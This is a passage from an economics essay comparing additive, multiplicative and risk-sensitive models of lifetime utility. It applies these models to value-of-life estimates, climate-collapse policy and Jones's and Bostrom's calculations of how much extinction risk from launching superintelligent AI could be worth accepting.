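The more general idea is temporal risk aversion. Suppose each of two periods can go well or badly. One lottery guarantees one good period and one bad one, with either order equally likely. Another gives an even chance of two good periods or two bad ones. Each period has the same chance of going well in both lotteries, so anyone with additive utility is indifferent between them. A temporally risk-averse person prefers the first. The risk of death resembles the second lottery, since death takes away all the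 later years together.

The multiplicative model captures this attitude by applying a concave function to the whole life. If S is the sum of flow utilities over the years lived, without discounting, lifetime utility is

U = (1 − e^(−κS)) / κ.

The parameter κ measures temporal risk aversion. As κ approaches zero, U approaches S. The name refers to the way the years multiply each other, since the exponential of a sum is a product.

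If κu is 0.02 per year, 40 certain years have a utility of 1 − e^(−0.8), or 0.551, and 80 years have 1 − e^(−1.6), or 0.798 (omitting the division by κ, which does not affect the ranking). The even chance of 0 or 80 years therefore has an expected utility of 0.399. A certain life of T years has the same utility when 1 − e^(−0.02T) = 0.399, so T = 25.5. The person would give up more than 14 of the 40 expected years to avoid the gamble, and would need a 69% chance of the long life to accept it over 40 certain years.

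Other concave functions would also produce aversion to the gamble. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, uses a concave utility over life-years. The exponential form has the advantage that past utility does not affect decisions about the future. If P is the utility already enjoyed and F is the utility still to come, e^(−κ(P+F)) equals e^(−κP) × e^(−κF). The factor e^(−κP) is the same for every possible future, so it cannot change their ranking. With a square root instead, a person's willingness to gamble would depend on how good their life had been so far.

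### Why the level of utility matters more

In the additive model, κ is zero and the life constant ū matters only if a choice affects survival. In the multiplicative model, ū also affects people's attitude to risk, because their aversion to gambles over length of life is κ × u.

With γ = 2 and ū = 7, flow utility at today's average consumption is 6, so κ = 1/300 gives κu = 0.02, as in the example. Raising ū to 13 doubles flow utility and κu, which lowers the value of the gamble on 0 or 80 years from 25.5 certain years to 16.3. Doubling consumption with ū at 7 has a smaller effect in the same direction, raising flow utility to 6.5 and lowering the value of the gamble to 24.5 years.

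The choice of which utility level to call zero is still arbitrary. Over a fixed horizon, adding the same number to the utility of every year, whether the person is alive or dead, multiplies e^(−κS) by a constant and leaves every ranking unchanged. But the gap in utility between being alive and being dead now affects more choices. Bommier points out that it even influences how people spread their consumption over time when they have no control over their risk of death, which never happens in the additive model.

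### What happens to the risk cutoff

The modeller also has to fit the life constant again after changing the utility function. Consider the earlier choice between today's consumption and a gamble that either doubles it for good or kills immediately, for someone with 40 years to live. In the multiplicative model, the VSL as a multiple of lifetime consumption is

[(e^(κuT) − 1) / (κuT)] × v(c),

where T is the number of years left and v(c) is the ratio u/(u′c). At κu = 0.02 and T = 40, the first factor is 1.53. A VSL of six times lifetime consumption then implies a v(c) of 3.9 instead of 6, and a life constant of 4.9 instead of 7.

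| Reward for taking the risk (γ = 2) | Additive, ū = 7 | Multiplicative, ū still 7 | Multiplicative, ū refitted to 4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption doubles | 7.7% | 5.0% | 7.3% |
| Consumption becomes infinite | 14.3% | 9.2% | 13.1% |

If the modeller keeps the old constant, temporal risk aversion cuts the largest acceptable risk by about a third. Refitting the constant to the VSL reverses most of that cut, because the VSL comes from people's choices about small risks of an early death and so already includes any special dislike they have of dying early. For an immediate gamble on higher consumption, a modeller who fits the constant to the VSL can therefore assume additivity with little error. However, refitting raises break-even consumption from 14% of today's average to 20%, which makes the model's implications for poor people worse.

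### When discounting and risk aversion look alike

An additive model with a 2% discount rate also gives the 25.5 years in the multiplicative example. At constant consumption, T years are worth flow utility times (1 − e^(−ρT))/ρ in the discounted model and times (1 − e^(−κuT))/(κu) in the multiplicative one. When ρ equals κu, the two models predict the same choices between lotteries over length of life, so those choices can't be used to distinguish them.

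Savings decisions may not reveal whether a life's utility is the sum of its years either. A temporally risk-averse person with no pure time preference still consumes early, because pleasures enjoyed when young make an early death less bad. If the hazard rate of death, h, and consumption are both constant, this person discounts future consumption at h + κu, whereas the additive person discounts it at h + ρ. Bommier proves more generally that, for any given pattern of mortality with a positive hazard at every age, models without time preference can approximate the behaviour of any additive model with non-negative time preference arbitrarily closely.

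The additive and multiplicative models give different discount rates when mortality changes. Bommier considers 30-year-old Americans who discount the future at 4% a year under the death rates of 1937, and calculates how their discount rate would change under the death rates of 1960. In the additive model it falls by 0.25 percentage points, exactly as much as the death rate at age 30 fell. In the multiplicative model it falls by 1.74 points. After 1960 the multiplicative rate rises slightly, because people could expect to live much longer and so had more to lose by dying young.

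He also compares workers who retire at 60 under the death rates of 1950 and 2000. Wealth at retirement rises by 14% in the additive model and 26% in the multiplicative one. Groups of Americans who die younger also tend to discount the future more, and the difference in discounting is far larger than the difference in death rates, which gives the multiplicative model some support. But these groups also differ in income and education, either of which could affect patience directly.

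### A collapse risk that depends on pollution

The same divergence appears when a society can change its risk of catastrophe. *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2014) studies an economy whose production emits greenhouse gases. As the gases accumulate, they raise the hazard rate of an irreversible collapse, and nothing people do beforehand can improve life afterwards. Each year, a planner decides how much output to consume, invest and give up for cleaner technology.

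They fit both models to the same economy, using output and emissions from DICE, William Nordhaus's model of climate and growth. The additive planner has a pure time preference of 1.5% a year, while the multiplicative planner has none but is averse enough to temporal risk to produce the same long-run interest rate. When the planners ignore the effect of pollution on the hazard, their paths for consumption and capital are almost identical, even after a 5% rise in productivity, so an economist who observed only this economy could not tell which planner was running it.

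The natural hazard of collapse is 0.001% a year. Once the stock of gases triples, pollution adds 0.01% a year in the low-risk case and 1% a year in the high-risk case.

| | Additive planner | Multiplicative planner |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Never adopts cleaner technology; consumption and pollution stay close to the path without climate risk | Starts cleaning up after 15 periods; keeps the stock below twice its pre-industrial level |
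| High risk | Makes no change of technology at first, then a moderate one; hazard from pollution is about 0.02% a year by 2100 | Diverts about 40% of output at once; keeps the hazard from pollution below the natural hazard |

The additive planner's path under high risk is close to the multiplicative planner's path under low risk. Switching from the additive to the multiplicative model therefore tightens policy about as much as multiplying the hazard by 100. These paths are simulated under one calibration, and the factor would differ in another economy.

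The formulas for the value of reducing the risk help to explain the result. Suppose consumption and the hazard rate μ are constant, and let θ be the additive planner's time preference, which equals κu. Both planners then assign the same expected utility to the future, u/(μ + θ). What differs is the value of a little more consumption today. The multiplicative planner cares about it mainly in case collapse comes soon, because otherwise lifetime utility will be high anyway. Collapse soon is unlikely, so consumption today is cheap to give up. The amounts the planners would pay per unit of hazard are

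additive: u / [u′ × (μ + θ)]

multiplicative: u / [u′ × μ].

The second is larger by a factor of 1 + θ/μ. With θ at 1.5%, the factor is 16 at a hazard of 0.1% a year and about 1,500 at the natural hazard. In a summary for the Paris School of Economics, Bommier, Lanz and Zuber say the difference is typically around tenfold, which corresponds to a hazard of about 0.17% a year.

Temporal risk aversion does not appear in the multiplicative formula. The planner pays what an additive planner with zero time preference would pay at the same consumption and hazard, and κ only keeps the interest rate at its observed level. Much of the stricter policy therefore comes from not discounting survival. The simulations support this reading. When Bommier and colleagues lower the additive planner's time preference to 0.1%, the rate Nicholas Stern used in his review of climate economics, and refit the multiplicative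 model to match, the two models recommend nearly the same path, mostly because the additive planner's path changes.

According to the abstract of the published version, Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2015), a fairly high discount rate can be compatible with large cuts in emissions. Unlike the additive model, the multiplicative model can match market interest rates without also discounting the value of avoiding collapse.

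Where utility is set to zero matters as much as which model the planner uses. In the main simulations, utility is zero at a consumption of about $1,000 a year, which is what people have left after the collapse. Lowering that level to about $10, which Bommier and colleagues associate with extinction, has roughly the same effect as raising the hazard 100-fold, whichever model is used. At their curvature of 2.1, the change makes the utility gap between starting consumption and collapse about 180 times larger.

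A planner's temporal risk aversion also needs a different defence from a person's. A person may reasonably fear an early death, but for the planner the same function implies that a known number of deaths is better than a gamble with the same expected number. Some economists consider this preference natural. Others, including Marc Fleurbaey, prefer the gamble, because when everyone lives or dies together, no one is left worse off than anyone else. Bommier and colleagues take no side.

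### How much the young have to lose

Temporal risk aversion also makes the VSL fall faster with age, because an early death is the worst outcome in the lottery over length of life and a risk-averse person pays relatively more to avoid it. Bommier fits both an additive model and one with temporal risk aversion to a VSL of $5 million at age 40. At around age 80, the VSL in the additive model is 3.4 times that in the other. The total value to American adults of the decline in mortality between 1970 and 2000 is about twice as high in the additive model, because most of the gains went to people over 40.

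Bommier and Villeneuve (2012) test the models against Aldy and Viscusi's estimate of how the VSL of American workers varies with age. The estimated VSL rises with age and then falls quickly. The additive model can match this pattern only with a discount rate of −8.1% a year, which would mean people care far more about the distant future than about the present. With a discount rate of at least 3%, the model explains at most 58% of the variation with age. Allowing any increasing, concave utility function raises this maximum to 79%.

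Adding one parameter for risk aversion over length of life raises it to 96%. The purely multiplicative model, which has no more parameters than the additive one, reaches 95% at the same 3% discount rate for consumption. The fitted curvature also becomes more credible, rising from 0.22 to 3.7.

To see what this means for policy, they compare two imaginary programmes of equal cost. Programme A cuts everyone's death rate by the same percentage, which mostly helps the old, and saves 2,000 lives. Programme B cuts everyone's death rate by the same absolute amount and saves 1,000 lives, spread much more evenly across age groups.

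| Measure of benefit | B relative to A, 3% discount rate | B relative to A, 7% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lives saved | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total willingness to pay, additive | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Total willingness to pay, with risk aversion over length of life | 1.95 | 1.72 |
| Sum of lifetime utilities, additive | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Sum of lifetime utilities, with risk aversion over length of life | 3.23 | 2.18 |

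At a 3% discount rate, programmes A and B are worth nearly the same when valued by additive willingness to pay instead of lives saved. Allowing for risk aversion as well makes B worth about twice as much as A. Bommier and Villeneuve conclude that standard cost-benefit analysis puts too little weight on the young.

The multiplicative model fits well but has two awkward implications. Its estimated aversion to risks over length of life is about 8 to 12% a year. At 8.3%, the value that goes with a 3% discount rate for consumption, an even chance of dying today or living 80 more years is worth only about eight certain years. The fitted utility function also reaches zero at 53% of average consumption, so anyone who consumes less than that would rather be dead. Both results suggest that something the model explains by preferences has another cause. The decline in the VSL at older ages that the model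 was fitted to match is also uncertain, since other wage and survey studies find a much weaker decline.

### Asking people about longevity risk

A survey can avoid some of these problems by asking directly about gambles over length of life. Delprat, Leroux and Michaud (2015), in *Evidence on individual preferences for longevity risk*, put such questions to members of the RAND American Life Panel, a US survey panel. About 75% of respondents were not neutral towards longevity risk. People in higher-income households were more likely to be risk averse, but the degree of risk aversion did not vary detectably with age or education.

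The 75% is the share of people who were not risk neutral, which could include people who like the risk, so it is not an estimate of how many are risk averse. A preference for the certain life also doesn't rule out additive utility, because someone with additive utility and a 2% discount rate prefers 40 certain years to an even chance of 0 or 80. The pattern by income distinguishes the models better. In the multiplicative model, aversion to the gamble rises with flow utility and so with consumption, whereas additive utility with a common discount rate gives rich and poor people the same attitude. The finding fits the multiplicative model, though richer people could differ in κ or in patience for other reasons.

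### Recursive preferences and the utility of death

Both models are special cases of a broader family called recursive preferences, in which utility this year depends on this year's consumption and next year's uncertain utility. The Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences that Growiec and Prettner suggest for models of AI risk also belong to this family, but a modeller who uses them cannot treat setting the utility of death to zero as just a normalisation.

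Bommier, Harenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Recursive Preferences, the Value of Life, and Household Finance*, explain why. Let V be the utility a person will have next year if alive, D the utility of being dead, π the probability of survival and a the coefficient of risk aversion. Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences replace the uncertain future with the single value

Q = [π × V^(1−a) + (1 − π) × D^(1−a)]^(1/(1−a)).

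If a is above 1 and D is zero, any risk of death reduces Q to zero, so death is infinitely bad. Many papers on household finance drop the term for death, which amounts to making D infinite. At a = 2, Q is then V/π. A future worth 6 if the person survives counts as 12 when the chance of survival is one half, so people in the model would prefer a higher risk of death. Researchers who study saving can overlook this because nobody in their models chooses a risk of death.

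Researchers who study the value of life have instead kept a below 1 and set D at zero. This makes survival good, but it can imply implausibly high saving when γ is above 1, as most evidence suggests it is. For example, someone with a 10% chance of surviving to next year, who must divide their wealth between this year and next, would save 91% of it if γ = 2, a = 0.5, and there were no interest or discounting. One paper avoids such behaviour by adding a health variable, but its correction implies that better health lowers utility.

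Bommier and colleagues recommend risk-sensitive preferences, which Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced in 1995. With death at zero and no other uncertainty, utility this year is

(1 − β) × u(c) − (β/k) × ln[π × e^(−kV) + 1 − π],

where β is the weight on the future and k measures risk aversion. As k approaches zero, this becomes the additive model. At k = 0.2, a future worth 6 with a one-half chance of survival counts as 2.1, compared with 3 in the additive model. These preferences never favour an action when another would turn out better in every circumstance, a condition that Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences generally violate. Adding a constant to the utility of living and of being dead also leaves all choices unchanged, so the modeller can again set death at zero.

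The size of the gap still matters, even for people who cannot change their risk of death. In a two-period example, Bommier and colleagues show that if living longer is good, more risk-averse people make an early death less bad by consuming more when young, saving less overall, leaving larger bequests and buying fewer annuities, which pay an income for as long as the buyer lives. If the model's constants make living longer bad, all these effects reverse. With realistic constants, the full model can explain why so few people buy annuities while also matching observed wealth and shareholding.

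### The case for keeping the sum

The additive model's main attraction is its simplicity. If consumption is constant, the VSL at any age is proportional to the discounted number of years a person can expect to live, so an analyst can convert the VSL at one age to the VSL at another with only a life table and a discount rate. Like the multiplicative and risk-sensitive models, the additive model with a constant discount rate is also consistent over time, meaning that a plan that is best at 30 is still best at 60 if nothing unexpected happens. In an earlier version of their paper, Bommier and Villeneuve (2004) list consistency over time, independence from the past and additivity as the standard model's three assumptions, and drop only additivity, which they find the least compelling.

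A stronger defence is that nobody has a reliable estimate of κ. Bommier and Villeneuve acknowledge that researchers still disagree about risk aversion over wealth after decades of work, and see no reason to expect risk aversion over length of life to be easier to measure. From their own data, they can mainly estimate the difference between the discount rate for consumption and the aversion to risks over length of life. Their model fits almost equally well with a discount rate of 3% or 7%, as long as the aversion is adjusted to match. Estimating the two separately would require data on both saving and safety from people who face different risks of death.

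Setting κ to zero is also an estimate, though, and the evidence for it is no better. For an immediate gamble on higher consumption, the table of cutoffs suggests that this assumption causes little error once the life constant is fitted to the VSL. It matters more when a modeller applies one age group's VSL to another or values a lasting reduction in the hazard of collapse. In those cases the modeller can run the calculation twice, first with ρ = 2% and κ = 0 and then with ρ = 0 and κu = 2%, refitting the life constant each time.

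## Counting longer life as the benefit

The largest risk worth taking rises sharply if a successful technology lengthens life as well as raising consumption. People are then risking years of life to gain more years, so the falling value of extra consumption no longer limits the risk they will accept.

### Halving mortality in Jones's model

Jones adds longer life to his model of a one-time risk. Without AI, 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, the death rate halves to 0.5% and life expectancy doubles to 200. The cutoffs for growth alone are the ones reported earlier, and those for longer life alone follow from his formula with growth kept at 2%:

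| Curvature, γ | Growth of 10%, same mortality | Longer life, same growth | Growth of 10% and longer life | Infinite consumption and longer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 28% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2 and 3, longer life accounts for nearly all of the acceptable risk. Mortality is part of r, the discount rate in Jones's formula, so r falls from 2% to 1.5%. If flow utility stays constant at u, welfare is u/r, and the cutoff is

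δ* = 1 − (u/0.02) / (u/0.015) = 1 − 0.015/0.02 = 25%.

The flow utility cancels, so neither the curvature nor the life constant affects this result. If a person values each year more, the loss from dying and the gain from living longer grow in the same proportion. Extra consumption, by contrast, can only raise flow utility toward its upper bound.

Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as existential risk. If an AI carries an extinction risk of 0.4% a year but cuts ordinary mortality from 1% to 0.5%, each person's total risk of death falls from 1% to 0.9% a year. Someone who cares only about their own survival would want the AI even if it brought no economic growth.

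The 25% also depends on discounting. Jones shows that with no discounting, doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50% in a society where the same number of people are born each year and all live equally long. He also lowers the discount rate r in his main model from 2% to 0.55%. With infinite consumption but no change in mortality, the cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. With halved mortality, the cutoff rises to 91.2%.

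Much of that last figure comes from population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and r falls from 0.55% to 0.05%. He offers the 50% example to show that this assumption is unimportant. The example confirms that a planner who hardly discounts the future can be justified in taking large risks for longer life, but 50% is far below 91%.

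### Bostrom's 97% cutoff

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts life-years rather than consumption. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means considering only the interests of people who already exist, and asks when launching a superintelligent AI would increase their life expectancy.

He assumes the average person would live 40 more years without the AI, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. With it, he supposes medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

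Death brings no further life-years, so a launch that kills everyone with probability δ gives each person (1 − δ) × 1,400 expected years. This is more than 40 if

δ < 1 − 40/1400 = 97.1%.

If the AI adds only 20 years, the cutoff is 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%.

Bostrom also weights each year by its quality. If life after the launch is twice as good as life before it, the cutoff for 20 extra years rises from 33.3% to 66.7%. For 1,400 years it rises only from 97.1% to 98.6%.

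The zero point of the quality scale affects the cutoff only when quality of life changes. Suppose present life scores 1 and later life scores 2, but a year scoring 0.5 is no better than being dead. Measured from 0.5, later life is three times as good as present life (1.5 versus 0.5), and the cutoff for 20 extra years rises from 66.7% to 78%.

Wealth alone may not be able to double the quality of a year. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, infinite consumption raises flow utility by a sixth, which would lift the cutoff for 20 extra years to 43%. A larger improvement would require something else, such as better health or products that do not exist yet.

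### Waiting for a safer launch

The 97% cutoff applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom next lets people wait while researchers make the AI safer. Let m₀ be the death rate before the launch (2.5% a year), m₁ the death rate after it (0.07%), and s the rate at which safety work reduces the risk δ. Waiting a little longer raises life expectancy as long as

s × δ > m₀ × (1 − δ) − m₁.

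The left side is the yearly fall in the risk from launching. The right side is the yearly chance of dying before a launch that one would have survived, minus the small chance of dying in that year even after a successful launch. Rearranging gives the risk at which to launch:

δ = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s).

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if the risk starts at 50% | Wait if the risk starts at 95% |
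|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* spotted the mistake.

Long waits are best only when the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly. If safety improves quickly, further waiting soon brings little benefit. If it barely improves, waiting loses more lives than it saves.

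Safety research may also speed up once researchers can study the finished system directly. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the AI is ten years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. After the AI arrives, the risk falls at 70% a year for 3.6 months, then at 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% from then on. The best pause before launching ends at one of these slowdowns, after 3.6 months if the risk starts at 20% and after 1.3 years if it starts at 50% or more.

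If people can also shorten the ten years of development, the best launch date at an initial risk of 20% is 8.7 years earlier than the AI would otherwise have arrived. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice relies on his assumption that safety research goes much faster once the system exists, and he chose the rates of safety progress for illustration.

He also makes the launch date depend on the results of safety tests. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, good test results allow an earlier launch, at a slightly higher risk.

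### Discounting, quality and diminishing value

Bostrom adds his other assumptions one at a time. The waiting times below are his and assume that the risk falls by 10% a year. The now-or-never cutoffs follow from his formulas if the risk never falls.

| Model | Cutoff if now or never | Wait at 20% initial risk | Wait at 50% | Wait at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years, no discounting | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
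| With a 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also with life twice as good after launch | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also with diminishing value of life-years | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting more than halves the now-or-never cutoff. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life count as 33, while an expected 40 count as 18. Discounting affects waiting less, because a falling risk makes a delay of a few years worthwhile either way.

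A higher quality of life after the launch favors launching earlier, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, people facing a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year would still wait about 3.6 years to improve their chance of living to enjoy it.

Discounting can also bring the launch forward if life is better afterward, because impatient people want the better life sooner. Bostrom attributes this reversal to the size of the quality difference, but his tables show that the speed of safety progress matters too. If life is twice as good after launch, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. When the risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, the same change lengthens the wait from 21.9 to 31.4 years.

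For the last row, Bostrom assumes that each additional year of life adds less value than the one before. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

### Keeping the utility of zero years finite

Bostrom models the diminishing value with a CRRA function, but applies it to the discounted, quality-adjusted years a person has left instead of to consumption. If x is that number of years, utility is

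x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ).

Here γ measures how fast extra years lose value, so estimates of γ from saving or investment do not apply. Bostrom bases his values on health economists' estimates. He uses 0.26 in the main text and 0.15 and 0.35 as alternatives. All three are below 1, so utility is zero at zero years and immediate death is a finite loss.

At γ = 1 or above, living zero more years would have a utility of minus infinity. A person choosing between launching now and never launching would then refuse any risk of immediate death, even for 1,400 years of life. In the model with waiting, launching today would be infinitely bad but launching tomorrow would not, because by then the person would have lived one more day. Neither result is evidence of how people value their lives.

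The cutoff falls quickly as γ approaches 1. Without discounting or a difference in quality, the prize of 1,400 years instead of 40 justifies a risk of

1 − (40/1400)^(1−γ),

which is 93% at γ = 0.26, 83% at γ = 0.5, 30% at γ = 0.9 and 3.5% at γ = 0.99.

A modeller who wants more curvature could apply the function to the whole life, including the years already lived. For a 30-year-old choosing between a total lifespan of 70 years and one of 1,430 years, the cutoff is then 78% at γ = 1 and 42% at γ = 2. The drawback is that two people with the same prospects but different ages would make different choices.

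The multiplicative form avoids both problems, since it is finite at zero years and ignores the past. The following calculation, which is not in Bostrom's paper, applies it to his prize with the earlier value of κu = 0.02 per year and no discounting:

δ* = 1 − (1 − e^(−0.02×40)) / (1 − e^(−0.02×1400)) = 1 − 0.551/1.000 = 45%.

This calculation treats 40 and 1,400 years as known lengths of life. If they are averages over uncertain lifetimes with constant death rates, as in Bostrom's timing models, the cutoff is 54%. Both cutoffs are far below 97% because utility is again bounded, this time in years of life instead of consumption. With known lengths, a life of 200 years justifies a risk of 44%, and the next 1,200 years add only one percentage point.

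| Years left without the AI | Cutoff for 1,400 years, adding up life-years | Cutoff for 1,400 years, κu = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.3% | 82% |
| 40 | 97.1% | 45% |
| 60 | 95.7% | 30% |

Bostrom notes that old and sick people should generally want an earlier launch than young and healthy ones. Their disagreement over a now-or-never launch is slight when life-years add up, but becomes a serious conflict under temporal risk aversion.

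Choices about ordinary lifetimes do little to settle which function is right. To accept a gamble between dying at once and doubling a remaining life of 40 years, a person with Bostrom's γ of 0.26 needs a 60% chance of winning, and a person with κu = 0.02 needs 69%. These attitudes are fairly similar, yet the first person would accept up to a 93% risk of death for 1,400 years of life, and the second only up to 45%. With κu = 0.083, a value from Bommier and Villeneuve's fit to workers' choices, the highest acceptable risk would be below 4%, though that value of κu seemed implausibly high for other reasons.

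Bostrom tests an exponential function of the same kind and finds waits broadly similar to those with CRRA. But he sets κ at only 0.004 per discounted, quality-adjusted year, to match the CRRA function's risk aversion at the size of the prize, about 65 such years. At the 18 such years a person can expect without the AI, that value implies much less risk aversion than the estimates he started from, so the test is mild.

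### What life-years leave out

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter likened accepting the 97% cutoff to killing 97% of people so that the rest could live longer. Bostrom replied that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. The simple model shows only that life expectancy rises, and he added the later models because the simple one leaves out so much else.

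Another commenter complained that 1,400 years was arbitrary, since a million years would have justified almost any risk. Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary, but said that his fuller models would not favor launching immediately in all but extreme cases even if people could live for a billion years. The formulas support this, since at a 3% discount rate and equal quality, replacing 1,400 years with an endless life raises the now-or-never cutoff only from 44% to 45%.

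Jan Kulveit objected to measuring the benefit in people's own life-years, because this leaves out their wishes for their children to have happy lives, for the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but said that wanting the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside. He also suggested that AI could help people understand the world by explaining it, and pointed out that most people already don't understand how most technology works.

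The paper argues that concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents and grandparents. This addresses the timing, but counting life-years also assigns the same zero to a death that leaves family and projects behind as to extinction, which ends those too.

Suppose leaving a living world behind is worth as much to a person as 40 more years of life. The cutoff for 20 extra years then falls from 33.3% to 1 − 80/100, or 20%. For a remaining life of 1,400 years, it falls only from 97.1% to 94.4%. Concern for what survives them therefore lowers the cutoff substantially when the gain in life is modest, but has little effect when the gain is very large, unless the value of extra years diminishes.

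A commenter tested a related change by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. In Bostrom's model, a small departure from self-interest greatly reduces the risk of extinction.

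Bostrom also told Kulveit that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete ethics. He treats it as one possible voice in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories each get some weight. Oliver Habryka objected that the view settles the answer before the modelling begins. By the same reasoning, he said, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that it can be useful to work out what a theoretical position implies, as he had done in earlier papers for a view that also counts future generations. Habryka agreed, but said that this paper often states its conclusions as if they did not depend on the view, for example when it calls risky surgery "the appropriate analogy" for superintelligence.

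Other critics accepted the person-affecting view but thought the comparison left out other ways to live longer, such as medicine that might extend lives without superintelligence, or brain preservation in the hope of later revival. Bostrom models a fall in mortality before the launch. If the AI is already available and the risk starts at 80%, a fall in mortality to 0.07% a year lengthens the best pause in one scenario from 6.3 to 18 years. But he gives no probability for such a breakthrough, so his main results leave it out. In the comments he said that progress in longevity medicine had been slow and that few people choose brain preservation.

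Some people may not want to live 1,400 years. Bostrom considers a "full cup" view, on which life beyond about 70 adds little, and agrees that it would make the best wait significantly longer. He rejects the view because people may be judging old age by the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The result suggests that old people value staying alive, but it cannot show how anyone would value their thousandth year.

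The average also doesn't show who benefits. If only a tenth of people receive the treatment, average life expectancy after a successful launch is 176 years, which gives a cutoff of 77%. The other nine tenths gain no years, so any risk shortens their life expectancy.

One commenter argued that some outcomes are worse than death, because an AI that served a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's model excludes such outcomes because its quality weights are always positive. If a launch had a 10% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years that were each as bad as a present year is good, the largest acceptable risk of extinction would fall from 97% to 77%.

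## Deciding whether death needs a discontinuity

A modeller may want to add a discontinuity at death because a utility of zero can look too mild for a loss so different from others. "Discontinuity" can mean that utility drops by a finite amount when someone dies, that utility falls without limit as someone nears starvation, or that no benefit makes up for any risk of death. These claims affect a model differently, and only the last conflicts with expected-utility theory.

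### A finite drop at death

Environmental economists already use finite drops. *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* describes models in which a catastrophe permanently cuts consumption or welfare to zero, and others in which welfare falls suddenly but can partly recover. Both kinds of drop fit in an expected-utility model, which multiplies the drop by its probability. In the running example (γ = 2 and ū = 7), death lowers utility from 6 to 0, so a 1 in 1,000 risk of death lowers expected utility by 0.006.

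Suppose a modeller finds zero too mild and sets the utility of death at −10. If ū stays at 7, the utility gap between living today and dying grows from 6 to 16, and the largest risk worth taking to double consumption falls from 7.7% to 3.0%. But the VSL also rises from $10 million to about $27 million. To restore the original VSL, the modeller has to lower ū by 10, to −3. Living then has a utility of −4 today and −3.5 at doubled consumption, so the largest risk worth taking is again 0.5/6.5, or 7.7%.

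The same is true of a penalty K that applies once, at the moment of death. Everyone dies eventually, so staying alive only postpones the penalty. At a discount rate ρ, each year of postponement is worth ρ × K, so the penalty has the same effect as adding ρ × K to the flow utility of every year alive. With ρ at 2% and K at 100, this is equivalent to raising ū from 7 to 9, and refitting ū to the VSL removes those 2 units. Without discounting, the penalty has no effect.

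Pain, fear and the grief of relatives all influence which small risks people accept, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) already includes them. An added penalty for death therefore counts the loss twice.

Adding a discontinuity at death makes sense if a catastrophe would bring a worse kind of death than those used to estimate the VSL. Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009), in *The influence of fear in decisions*, cite research by Chilton and colleagues that estimated dread's contribution to the value of preventing a death at 19% for pedestrian accidents and 98% for rail accidents. They also cite Viscusi's finding that people value preventing a death from terrorism almost twice as highly as preventing one from a natural disaster. If a catastrophic death were twice as bad as an ordinary one, the gap would be 12 and the cutoff for doubling consumption would fall to 4%. An extra penalty for extinction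 needs a separate justification, because VSL studies measure risks to individuals.

A finite gap can also make some risks impossible to compensate if utility has a ceiling. Hammond (2015), in *Catastrophic Risk, Rare Events, and Black Swans*, builds on work by Jacques Drèze and Michael Jones-Lee to describe a critical probability of catastrophe above which no income is enough. In the running example, this probability is 1/7, the highest risk worth taking for infinite consumption. (Hammond's printed formula uses the utility of having no income, but this argument needs the ceiling on utility in its place.) Someone who says that no sum would make up for a 15% chance of death may simply have a finite gap and a ceiling on utility.

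### Utility that falls without limit

With γ at 1 or above and death at zero, the model ranks life below break-even consumption as worse than death, and there is no limit to how much worse. At γ = 2 and ū = 7, living permanently on a thousandth of today's average has a utility of −993. A person with a 99% chance of keeping today's consumption and a 1% chance of such destitution has an expected utility of

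0.99 × 6 − 0.01 × 993 = −4,

so they would rather die for certain. Nobody could survive on so little, and in the model utility jumps up to zero when starvation finally kills them. Log utility has the same flaw in a milder form. With ū = 6, the destitute life has a utility of −0.9, and the 1% chance of it hardly matters.

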